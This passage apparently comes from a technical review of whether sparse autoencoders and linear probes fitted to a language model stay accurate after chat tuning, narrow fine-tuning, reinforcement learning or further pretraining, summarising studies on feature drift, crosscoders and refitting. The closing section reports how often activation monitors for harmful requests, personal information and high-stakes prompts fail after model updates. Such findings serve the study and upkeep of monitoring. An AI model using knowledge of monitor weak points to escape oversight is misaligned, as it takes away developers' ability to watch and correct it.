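An SAE trained on the chat model and its conversations did about 9 points better than the frozen one, despite training on only 0.5 billion tokens. The frozen SAE's loss is real but modest compared with the fifth to a third of the variance that published SAEs commonly fail to explain in the models they were trained on.

The two Qwen models were exceptions, with hardly any loss in any setting. Galichin and colleagues suggest that Alibaba had already put a lot of conversation into Qwen's pretraining data, which would make the base and chat versions more alike. A loss in Qwen2.5-7B may also go undetected because one direction accounts for nearly all the variance in its activations. Delisle and Tan found that this direction still carries 99.7% of the variance when the first token of each text and all special tokens are excluded. In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding these tokens cuts the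 dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%. Galichin and colleagues excluded only the markers that open and close a text, but if the 99.7% holds for their data, an eight-point loss outside the dominant direction would lower their measure by less than 0.03 points. Measuring the Qwen SAEs again without that direction would show which explanation is right.

### Feature drift

An obvious explanation for good transfer is that tuning barely changes the activations. Galichin and colleagues argue that this isn't the whole story. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through each base model and its chat version and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. These made up 13–17% of all tokens, depending on depth. On them they calculated two ratios. The first is the explained ratio,

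$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \mathrm{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})\rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}\rVert^2},$$

with the top and bottom each averaged over tokens. A value below 1 means the SAE's copy is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The second is the intersection ratio,

$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|},$$

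where $F$ is the set of features that fire on the token. It is 1 when the same features fire in both models and 0 when none do.

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, and the intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. If 100 features fire per token in each model, an intersection ratio of 0.1 means that about 18 are the same in both, and 0.5 means about 67. So the old dictionary could still describe the chat model's activations, but with a rather different set of features. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. According to them, tuning mostly changes when existing features fire and creates few new ones.

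The filter produces part of this result. When two activations have equal length and a cosine below 0.9, the squared distance between them is more than 20% of their squared length. An SAE that misses 10% of the squared length therefore scores below 0.5 on every such token, regardless of how tuning changed the model. The filter also picks out the tokens on which different features are most likely to fire. A useful test would be to add random noise of the same size to the base activations and measure how much the selection changes.

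Even so, feature drift would explain how old feature labels can become wrong while reconstruction stays accurate. Galichin and colleagues looked for such a change in Gemma-2-2B's refusals of harmful requests. They ranked the SAE's features by how much more strongly each fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones, separately for the base model and the chat model. The two top-64 lists shared only 5 features, so someone using the base model's list would have been watching mostly the wrong features after tuning. In a causal test, features from the chat model's list influenced whether the model refused, while those from the base model's list had much less effect.

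Some of the difference between the lists may be due to format, because the chat model's activations came from the end of its conversation template (the fixed markers around each message) and the base model's came from a newline after a plain instruction. The 64 chat features also reproduced the model's refusal direction only roughly, with a cosine of 0.51, so refusal could still involve something that the old dictionary lacks.

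### Does tuning add features?

To look for features that exist only in the chat model, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used crosscoders. A crosscoder is an SAE that reads the activations of two models together and gives each feature one firing strength $z_j$ but two directions, one per model:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{base}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

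A crosscoder feature appears to belong to the chat model alone if its base direction shrinks to almost nothing. On the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a standard crosscoder found 3,176 such features, but most were artefacts. The usual training penalty on the size of the directions can push a weak base direction to zero even though the base model uses it. The penalty can also lead the crosscoder to represent a shared concept with one feature for the chat model and a different set of features for the base model, which hides the fact that the concept is shared.

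Minder and colleagues detected these cases by checking how well a supposedly chat-only feature could predict the base model's activations. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch and does not penalise their size. This crosscoder produced far fewer artefacts, and its chat-only features included ones for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

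These features also affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the contribution of selected features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 selected features closed 50% of the gap to the real chat model's predictions over the early tokens of an answer, while adding the other half closed 6%.

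About 40% of the chat-only features fire mostly on conversation template tokens. These tokens are absent from the web text used to train a base SAE, and from any test on web text. A frozen SAE could therefore score well on such a test but fail to capture the chat model's activations on template tokens, where much of its chat-specific behaviour begins.

These results don't rule out feature drift, because a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started firing in different contexts, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. If both models have a direction for some concept but only the chat model uses it on harmful requests, the crosscoder may well list it as chat-only. The difference matters to the developer because an old feature that fires in new contexts needs a new label, which takes little work, while a new direction that the dictionary can't express needs a refit.

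### Narrow fine-tuning

Training on one narrow subject can leave clearer traces in a model's activations than the much larger training that produces a chat model. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 narrowly tuned versions of seven models, with subjects including false facts about baking and risky financial advice. They ran unrelated web text through each model before and after the narrow training and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five token positions.

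An AI agent given words and sample texts derived from the averages identified at least the broad subject of the training, or the flaw it had introduced, for 91% of the models. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no trace of this kind. The narrow subject was still recognisable when the tuned model was compared with the original base model, although that difference also included all the chat tuning.

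The trace is close to a constant vector added to the activations for every text, so a new threshold should be enough to repair a probe. In an SAE with fixed thresholds, entries that point along the vector could start firing almost everywhere. Subtracting the average shift before the activations reach the SAE should undo much of this, but it would not undo changes that differ between texts.

Overfitting seems to cause the trace. Every training example shares a subject, so the model lowers its loss by representing that subject all the time. Mixing in one pretraining document for every ten narrow ones weakened the trace considerably, and mixing in two for every narrow one removed most of it. With this mixing, the model sometimes learned the intended facts less well. Developers' post-training data is usually varied, so tests on narrowly tuned models may exaggerate this kind of drift.

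That caution applies to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026), which reports large changes after very little training. Chopra tuned four copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, for which Google has released SAEs, on one task each: logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling tools. The first three copies were trained on 2,000 examples and the last on only 50. The raw activations barely changed direction, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96 in every case. But the frozen SAE's feature activations changed a great deal at layer 22 of 26, where their cosine similarity fell to 0.56 for inference and 0.71 for mathematics and refusals. At layer 7 it stayed between 0.87 and 0.95.

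When two activations of equal length have a raw cosine of 0.96, the drift vector between them is still 28% as long as either activation. A stable dominant direction could also make the movement look smaller than it is, but Delisle and Tan's figures for Gemma 3 1B imply that this direction carries only about half the variance at layers 7 and 13 and a quarter at layer 22. It can therefore explain only part of the contrast at layer 22.

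The SAE's thresholds probably explain some of the remaining change. A small shift in the activations can switch an entry on or off, and in a dictionary of 262,144 entries, one entry can replace a nearly identical one without any change in meaning. Chopra didn't compare the change with the effect of random noise of the same size. Chopra also didn't report the reconstruction error, so the SAE may still have reconstructed the activations well. The result is evidence that features fire differently after tuning, but it doesn't establish that the SAE failed.

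Chopra also concludes that training on refusals disrupts early layers more than the other tasks do, because it changed 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The method takes the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of drift, so the counts reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. But measured by cosine, training on refusals changed layer 22 more than layer 7, as did every other task.

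### What refitting restores

When a frozen SAE fails, the developer can train it further on the tuned model's activations. The 2024 team tried this with their Mistral SAE, using the chat model's activations on 5 million tokens without removing the very large activations. The refitted SAE matched the loss and explained variance of one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, 160 times as much data, and had fewer active features per token. This was a first attempt, and the team had not tuned the settings. The savings over many versions depend on more than token counts, as the section on later versions explains.

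The team had not checked whether people could interpret the refitted features as easily as those of the new SAE. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) come closest to filling this gap in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B through five generations, each on text written by the generation before, and gave a control version of each model the same amount of training on human text. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity on human text (the exponential of its loss) was 2.13 times the control's, so the models had degraded in a way that sensible instruction tuning avoids.

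The frozen SAEs fell further behind the control with each generation. In Gemma the early layer hardly changed and the late layer changed most, the same pattern with depth that Chopra found. Refitting closed most of the gap in reconstruction for both models. To test whether the features were still useful, Gupte and colleagues trained small probes on either all of the SAE's features or only the best one, two or five for a concept. On Pythia, probes on all the features did as well as the control's, but probes on the best few remained worse after refitting, which means the information was still there but spread over more features. On Gemma, refitting repaired most of the damage that these probes detected.

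Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified, linear autoencoder whose decoder $W$ has $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1. It reconstructs an activation by projecting it with $P = WW^\top$. If $P_0$ is the projection learned on the old model, $P_t$ the best one for the new model and $\Sigma_t$ the covariance of the new activations, the extra error from keeping the old dictionary is

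$$\mathrm{tr}\big[(P_t - P_0)\,\Sigma_t\big] \ge 0.$$

Refitting removes this error. But rotating the directions among themselves, by replacing $W$ with $WQ$ for an orthogonal matrix $Q$, leaves the projection unchanged:

$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

Reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but a concept that was represented by one feature may now be spread over dozens. A real SAE has less freedom, because only a few features can fire at once. The argument shows that a refit can restore reconstruction without restoring features, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

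It is also unclear whether refitting caused the result on Pythia. Gupte and colleagues didn't train new SAEs from scratch on the later generations, and new SAEs might have spread the concepts just as widely. They also trained each sequence of models only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error and used fewer features than SAEs for base models, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting machine-written text. After refitting an SAE, the developer should therefore test it again on the task she uses it for, and have a sample of the labels rechecked.

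### Tuning fractions in these experiments

Developers have not published how many tokens they used to tune most of the chat models, but the amount can be roughly estimated for a few. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, and Google pretrained Gemma 3 1B on 2 trillion. Mistral AI has not disclosed its pretraining total, so the estimate for MetaMath assumes at least 1 trillion. It also assumes three passes over MetaMath's 395,000 problems at 250 tokens each. The estimates in the other rows use 1,000 tokens per example, which is generous for short tasks.

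| Tuned model | Tuning tokens | Tuning fraction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 chat models, supervised stage only | About 2 billion | About 0.01% | Almost no added unexplained variance |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | About 300 million | At most 0.03% | Ten points more unexplained variance |
| Gemma 3 1B, 40,000 documents on false facts | About 40 million | About 0.002% | Readable trace in activations; no SAE test |
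| Gemma 3 1B, 2,000 task examples | At most 2 million | At most 0.0001% | Feature cosine of 0.56–0.71 at layer 22 |

The results don't vary consistently with the fractions. Differences in measures, data variety and learning rates explain some of that. All the fractions are also tiny, and good transfer at 0.01% is weak evidence about transfer at 10%. The lowest share that a developer disclosed for 2025 or 2026 was just over 9%, which is about 800 times the estimate for Qwen2.5 and 300 times the upper limit for MetaMath.

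Chopra's experiment is the only one of these that tracked an SAE during a supervised fine-tuning run. On the inference task, the feature cosine at layer 22 was 0.74 after 400 examples, then 0.68, 0.64, 0.60 and 0.56 after 2,000. More than half of the drop came in the first fifth of training, but the cosine was still falling at the end.

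## Sparse autoencoders after reinforcement learning and across pretraining

Short runs of reinforcement learning seem to disturb a frozen SAE only a little, but the evidence comes from small models whose tuning was a tiny fraction of their pretraining. Pretraining checkpoints span far more training, and activations change much more between them.

### A frozen SAE before and after a short run

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, tested the same frozen SAE on a model before and after reinforcement learning, because their training method depends on it. The method builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the group-scoring method that DeepSeek uses. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, which is crude, since a wrong answer can contain many good steps. SAEPO adjusts the credit token by token:

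$$A_t = A_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\hat{S}_t$$

Here $A_{\text{answer}}$ is the ordinary credit, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the adjustment. To calculate $\hat{S}_t$, the training software runs the token's activation through the SAE and compares the resulting features with those of tokens in other answers to the same question. The score is high if the features resemble those in correct answers more than those in incorrect ones.

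Zhao and colleagues trained the SAE on activations from layer 21 of Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the model read web text. The SAE had 65,536 features, of which about 8 fired per token. They froze it and trained the model for 250 steps, once with GRPO and once with GSPO, a variant that limits how far each update can change the probability of a whole answer. Then they ran the same maths and code answers through each version of the model and measured the cosine similarity between its activations and the SAE's reconstructions of them.

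| Text and model | Reconstruction cosine | Share of the 1,000 most frequent features still in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, before training | 0.957 | |
| Maths, after GRPO | 0.932 | 94.3% |
| Maths, after GSPO | 0.940 | 94.8% |
| Code, before training | 0.952 | |
| Code, after GRPO | 0.945 | 96.6% |
| Code, after GSPO | 0.949 | 97.1% |

The drops in cosine similarity look tiny partly because a small change in a cosine near 1 can mean a large relative change in error. If a reconstruction has the best possible length, it misses a share $1 - \cos^2$ of the activation's squared length. On maths that share rose from about 8% to 13% after GRPO, so the error grew by more than half. On code it rose from about 9% to 11%. A stable dominant direction, like those Delisle and Tan found in other Qwen models, would make all these figures overstate the quality of the reconstructions.

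The feature lists are also a lenient test because they depend on how often a feature fires across all the text. A feature could start firing on different tokens and stay in the same place on the list. Galichin and colleagues compared features token by token after chat tuning and found much less overlap, although they looked only at the tokens whose activations had changed most.

The test used answers the model wrote before reinforcement learning, but a developer would use the SAE on answers from the trained model, which tend to be longer. The test therefore leaves out the effect of the switch to new text, which in chat tuning did about twice as much damage as the change in weights. Zhao and colleagues also ran the test only on the model whose SAE had worked best before reinforcement learning. At that stage, the SAEs for their two larger models, Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo-3-7B, had reconstruction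 cosines of only 0.80 and 0.85 on maths.

Another problem is that the SAE influenced the training. The model learned to favour tokens whose features resembled those in correct answers, which may have kept its activations in a region that the SAE reconstructs well. This preference may also have had the opposite effect if some tokens scored well for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. The training sent no gradient through the SAE, so the SAE could affect the model only by making some tokens more likely than others. Zhao and colleagues report the reconstruction figures only for models trained with their method, so these cannot be compared with figures for a model trained with ordinary GRPO.

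The SAE did remain useful during part of the run. Over three runs, its signal raised the average score on six maths benchmarks from 36.0% to 39.3%, and in one run with the signal reversed the score was 25.5%. In a timed run with GRPO, however, accuracy on the training problems was 25.8% after two hours and 28.7% at the end, after nearly six hours. So most of the signal's benefit came early, when the model had probably drifted least.

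### Following features through training

A before-and-after test doesn't show when the change happened. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned for chat, on maths problems for 600 steps. They saved one version at the start and one after every 50 steps, then trained a single SAE on activations from all 13 versions together, a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. Because the versions share one SAE, feature 4974 is the same direction in all of them, whereas separately trained SAEs number their features arbitrarily.

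Du and colleagues define a feature's drift as the change in its average activation,

$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(600) - \bar{a}_f(0),$$

where $\bar{a}_f(t)$ is the average after $t$ steps. About ten of the 12,288 features accounted for most of the change. Those that grew stronger fire on arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the breaks between reasoning steps. Those that weakened fire on the people, objects and units in a problem and on connecting prose.

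The largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. Late layers also changed most under supervised tuning in Chopra's experiment and under repeated training on generated text in the experiment by Gupte and colleagues. A developer who can choose which layer to read will therefore probably need to refit less often with a middle layer than a late one.

About 86% of the growth in the strengthened features happened before the first saved checkpoint, at step 50, but the set of active features kept changing after that. Its overlap with the starting set, calculated like the intersection ratio in the chat-tuning tests, fell steadily to 0.716 by step 600. If that is the overlap for a typical input, about 27 of the 32 active features were still the same. Such changes may not show up in mean activations, because a feature can stop firing on some prompts and start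 firing on others while its mean stays the same.

The training schedule also contributed to the slowdown by lowering the learning rate towards zero. When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, the model started improving again. The share of problems it solved, ignoring format, rose from 30% to 41%, and 98% of its answers ended up in the required format. The researchers don't report SAE measurements for this longer run, so we don't know whether the features kept drifting too.

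These drift figures were measured at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. Drift may be larger on the tokens the model writes, since reinforcement learning acts on those. Drift measured on training problems could also be a very misleading guide to drift on new problems, and vice versa. In one heavily trained run, the model learned to give bare answers to training problems, which cut their average length from 205 tokens to 9, but it still wrote answers of normal length to new problems.

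A developer also can't draw up a single list of features to distrust, because which features drift depends partly on the training method. When Du and colleagues repeated the experiment with other training methods, the drifts of individual features had an average correlation of 0.42 between methods. The features that weakened most under GRPO and under an older method, REINFORCE, had an overlap of 0.61, but those that strengthened most had an overlap of only 0.28.

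### What a pooled SAE cannot test

The pooled SAE left 52.1% of the variance unexplained in the starting model and 53.9% in the final one. Because its training data included the final model, this small difference doesn't show that a frozen SAE would stay accurate.

Suppose reinforcement learning adds a new direction $u$ to the activations, so that

$$x_{\text{tuned}} = x_{\text{start}} + c\,u.$$

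An SAE trained only on the starting model has no feature for $u$ and may miss a squared length of up to $c^2$ on every token. The pooled SAE's training data includes $u$ in up to 12 of the 13 versions, so it can learn a feature for $u$. Reconstruction would then stay equally good throughout the run, and the new direction would show up as one strongly amplified feature. A pooled SAE is therefore useful for finding new features, but its good reconstruction can hide from developers that an SAE trained on the starting model now reconstructs the tuned model poorly.

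Other results from the same experiments suggest that at least some of the amplified directions existed before reinforcement learning. When Du and colleagues added those directions to the starting model's activations, the share of answers in the required format rose from 9% to 60%, compared with 53% after reinforcement learning. Adding random directions didn't have the same effect, so the starting model's final computations must already have responded to the amplified ones. Showing the starting model worked examples also shifted its features in a similar pattern (correlation 0.46).

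An SAE trained only on the starting model may therefore have features for much of what changed. To test this, one could train a second SAE on the version from step 0 and compare the errors of both SAEs on the version from step 600. The difference would measure how much error is added by not training on the tuned model.

### Comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning appears to create fewer new features than supervised fine-tuning. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 maths problems. One copy of each model imitated worked solutions from a stronger model. The other wrote its own solutions with GRPO and learned only from whether the final answer was right.

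They then trained a crosscoder, the tool that Minder and colleagues used on chat models, on the middle layer of the base model and both tuned copies. The length of a feature's direction for a model shows how much that model uses it, so the RL model's share of a feature is

$$\frac{\lVert d_{\text{RL}}\rVert_1}{\lVert d_{\text{base}}\rVert_1 + \lVert d_{\text{SFT}}\rVert_1 + \lVert d_{\text{RL}}\rVert_1}.$$

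A feature's share is one third in every model if all three use it equally, and close to 1 in one model if the others barely use it. Many features belonged mainly to the supervised model, and far fewer to the RL model. Crosscoders that compared one tuned copy at a time with its starting model showed the same difference, including for Llama 3.1 8B.

Shi and colleagues attribute this contrast to the kind of feedback. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every token of a solution, while reinforcement learning lets it keep its own style as long as the answer is right. A penalty for diverging from the starting model can't explain the contrast, because they trained without one.

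The learning rate could explain the contrast, though. It was $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for supervised fine-tuning and $10^{-6}$ for reinforcement learning, so with an optimiser such as Adam, a single supervised step could move a weight about 50 times as far. Running both methods at several learning rates would show how much of the contrast comes from the objective. Developers tend to use low rates for reinforcement learning, so the result may still hold in practice, but a developer who raises the rate can't rely on it.

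Some of the supervised model's features may also be artefacts of the kind Minder and colleagues found, because Shi and colleagues used the standard crosscoder penalty. The same penalty applied to the RL copy, but the number of false features may well grow as two models move apart.

Changes in behaviour also suggest that supervised fine-tuning had wider effects than reinforcement learning (RL). On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before tuning, 76.1% after RL on maths and 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning on maths. Part of that drop may come from answers in the wrong format. Even so, a frozen SAE seems safer to use on ordinary text with the RL-tuned model than with the supervised one.

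The supervised run probably used less compute, too. Reinforcement learning trained on eight solutions per problem, at about $8N$ operations per token, while supervised fine-tuning trained on about one, at $6N$. For solutions of equal length, reinforcement learning would use over ten times as much compute while creating fewer new features. A breaking fraction for one method would therefore be a poor estimate for the other.

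Shi and colleagues also compared the base model with five checkpoints from each run. The 50 features most specific to the supervised model stayed largely the same from early in training, while the RL model's list kept changing until near the end. Reinforcement learning may keep reorganising the model, or the list may have changed because few features are really specific to the RL model, in which case the rank of many in the top 50 would be mostly noise. Feature numbering could also have contributed, because the team trained a new crosscoder for each checkpoint and notes elsewhere that separately trained crosscoders don't number their features alike. The stable supervised lists suggest that some of the numbering carried over, though perhaps less well for the weaker RL features.

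### Many weights stay the same

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only about 5–30% of a model's parameters across several training methods and model families.

Rounding probably explains part of it. Developers often store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by roughly 0.00006 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, that takes about 60 full-sized steps in the same direction. Many weights will have moved by less than that, so they look unchanged.

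The activations that a frozen SAE receives can change a lot even when most weights stay the same. Each number that a layer computes is a weighted sum of thousands of inputs. If a fifth of the weights change in a matrix with 4,096 inputs, an average of about 800 weights change in each output's sum. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes to most matrices had nearly full rank, so they can move activations in almost any direction. A LoRA update can change every entry of a matrix, but its low rank limits it to fewer directions.

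### How small these runs were

Alibaba pretrained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, so the tuning fractions can be estimated. For SAEPO, 32,275 answers from the starting model contained 43.8 million tokens, or about 1,360 each. At that length, the 64,000 answers used in the training run contained about 87 million tokens. Each token required about $10N$ operations instead of $8N$ because the run included a penalty for diverging from the starting model. The tuning fraction was therefore about 0.0004%. It would have been 0.0024% if every answer had reached the limit of 8,192 tokens.

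Du and colleagues don't report how many answers they used per step. The table's estimate for them is based on 1,024 answers per step of 1,000 tokens each, which is probably high. The estimate for Shi and colleagues is based on the assumption that every answer reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens.

| Reinforcement learning run | Tokens sampled | Tuning fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | About 87 million | About 0.0004% |
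| Du and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 600 steps | Under about 600 million | Below 0.01% |
| Shi and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | At most 6.2 billion | At most 0.02% |
| Shi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | At most 6.2 billion | At most 0.05% |

The lowest share that a developer disclosed for 2025 or 2026 was just over 9%. That is about 200 times the highest figure in the table and more than 20,000 times the estimate for SAEPO, the only one of these runs that tested a frozen SAE.

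Extrapolating that far gives very different answers depending on how the error grows. In the SAEPO run, the share of squared length that the SAE missed on maths rose by nearly five points. If it kept rising at that rate per unit of compute, the reconstruction would be useless before the tuning fraction reached 0.01%. If most of the change came early, as with the features that Du and colleagues tracked, the SAE might lose little more over a much longer run. Tests at several points in one run could distinguish these two cases, but Zhao and colleagues report results only for the start and the end.

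Rewards carry little information, which is a reason to expect slower drift per unit of compute, as Ord's argument suggests, but that drift has not been measured. A more useful experiment would be to fit an SAE to an open base model and test it on a version whose tuning used at least a tenth of the training compute.

### Activations during pretraining

Pretraining checkpoints give a rough idea of what much more training does to a model. We can treat an early checkpoint as the base model and the rest of pretraining as tuning. The tuning fraction between two checkpoints is then the share of the later model's training that took place after the earlier checkpoint.

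*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared middle-layer activations across checkpoints of three models with about a billion parameters each. In Pythia-1B, the activations changed sharply between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, while accuracy on subject-verb agreement tests rose from chance to over 90%. On the scale above, this training interval is a tuning fraction of 97%.

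Activations can keep changing after performance levels off. OLMo-1B's accuracy had mostly stopped rising by 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept shifting up to 3 trillion tokens, so about 99% of those tokens came after accuracy levelled off. BLOOM-1B showed subtler changes between 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, which is 84% of the 341 billion. Stable benchmark scores therefore don't guarantee that an old SAE still fits the model's activations.

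Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features each on pairs and triplets of these checkpoints. Replacing activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions usually added less than 0.2 to the model's loss, even at early checkpoints. But a crosscoder trains on every checkpoint it covers and learns a separate encoder and decoder for each, so this result, like the pooled SAE's, doesn't test a frozen tool.

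The crosscoders reveal more about individual features. For each checkpoint, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much setting a feature to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb, then calculated that checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect across checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, a feature for plural nouns that describe people had 2% of its effect at 1 billion tokens and 68% at 4 billion. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at 286 billion. One for the letters "man" had 52% at 1 billion, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. A feature can evidently keep a recognisable meaning while its effect on the model's answers grows and shrinks, so a developer who uses a feature for steering needs to retest its effect as well as its label.

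### SAEs for the final layer's weights

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, did test frozen SAEs across pretraining, but on weights instead of activations. They studied the unembedding matrix, which turns the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The matrix has one row $w_v$ per token $v$, and the token's score is

$$\ell_v = h \cdot w_v,$$

where $h$ is the last activation after normalisation.

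SAEs trained to reconstruct the rows of Pythia-160M's final matrix worked on that matrix but failed on those from early checkpoints. New SAEs trained separately at each checkpoint explained 73–82% of the variance in its rows, so the early rows could largely be reconstructed. But these new SAEs were hardly sparse, using roughly 900 to 1,150 features for a row of only 768 numbers.

Directions that fade during training would explain the failure, because an SAE trained only on the final matrix is unlikely to learn them. In a dictionary that He and colleagues trained jointly on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, 24% of the features were strong early and then decayed. Only 0.02% did so in a dictionary whose checkpoints started at step 256 of 143,000.

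The result doesn't carry over directly to activations. An SAE for the unembedding matrix reconstructs a fixed set of about 50,000 rows, while an ordinary SAE reconstructs vectors that depend on the input. The matrix can also change without affecting the model's output. If the final normalisation doubles one entry of every activation and the matching entry of every row is halved, the scores stay the same, but the SAE has different rows to reconstruct. An SAE in a middle layer is not trained on this matrix.

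At the last layer, a token gets a high score only if the activation points along that token's row of the unembedding matrix, so the activations and the matrix have to change together. He et al. tested this by combining the activations from one checkpoint with the unembedding matrix from another. After the first phase of training, each checkpoint's activations worked best with its own matrix or that of a neighbouring checkpoint. A frozen SAE or probe at the last layer probably becomes mismatched with the activations in a similar way as training goes on.

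The developer's problem also runs in the other direction, since she wants to use an earlier model's SAE on a later model. The SAE for the final matrix seems to have failed because early features had faded. An early model's SAE could instead fail because the later model has gained features, and neither failure implies the other.

### Early pretraining and late tuning

In all three Pythia models that He and colleagues examined, the unembedding matrix reorganised most between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining. This window runs roughly from step 512 to step 1,600. By step 1,600, about two thirds of the model's training so far had taken place since step 512. That is a tuning fraction of 68% on the developer's scale, so the result does not show that 1% more training breaks an SAE.

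The timing also depends on training settings. He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. Features typically peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate, and step 32 with four times the normal rate. Total training was the same each time. They ran each setting only once, but the order was consistent and fits other evidence that learning rate affects drift separately from compute. In OLMo-2-7B, the largest reorganisation came later, at 1–3% of the first training stage, and was not clearly different from chance.

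Early pretraining is probably more disruptive than tuning for other reasons. It starts from random weights, so most features have yet to form, and its learning rates are usually much higher. Tuning starts from a working model and can often reuse what the model has already learned, as Du and colleagues' steering results suggest. But the comparison may understate how disruptive tuning can be in one respect, because pretraining text is broad and its objective stays the same, while a long reinforcement learning run can push repeatedly on one kind of task.

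Later pretraining checkpoints would be a better stand-in for tuning. EleutherAI published checkpoints of its Pythia models for every 1,000 training steps. The checkpoints at steps 130,000, 71,000 and 21,000 have 9%, 50% and 85% of training left, close to the tuning fractions that DeepSeek, xAI and Cursor have disclosed or implied. All three come well after the early reorganisation. A researcher could train an SAE on the activations at each of these steps and test it unchanged on the final model. That would measure how well a frozen SAE works after large amounts of continued pretraining, though reinforcement learning at the same fractions could have quite different effects.

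## Probes after tuning: how often they fail and what repair takes

Researchers have tested frozen probes on many more tuned models than they have frozen SAEs, with seemingly conflicting results. In one benchmark, small fine-tuning runs cut the AUC of more than 40% of probes by at least 0.05. In another experiment, probes fitted to base models worked about as well on the reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled from them. Differences in the task, the tokens the probe reads and the variety of the tuning data probably explain most of the conflict. Refitting a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model costs about a cent in compute, so most of the cost of repair comes from getting labels and checking that the new probe works.

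### A benchmark of 2,520 cases

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted linear probes to two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested them unchanged on updated versions of the same models. The probes covered four tasks:

- telling harmful requests from harmless ones
- detecting personal information
- detecting high-stakes situations in synthetic prompts
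- telling unsafe requests from safe ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process, using a set of 450 prompts called XSTest.

Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained five copies of each on different subsets of the data.

Some of the twelve updates were quantizations, which store a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run, without further tuning. The others were LoRA fine-tunes on general instructions, on safety data or on rewriting text to remove personal information. Duan tested each LoRA correction both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. One more update used QLoRA, which trains the correction on top of a quantized model.

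All the probes started with an AUC of at least 0.75. Duan counts a fall of 0.05 or more as a large drop, and a final AUC below 0.70 as an operational failure.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
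| LoRA as an add-on | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The number of cases makes the evidence look broader than it is. The 720 LoRA cases come from six fine-tuning runs, three per model, and the merged cases reuse those runs. The QLoRA cases come from two runs, both on safety data, so their higher failure rate may be due more to the data than to the quantization.

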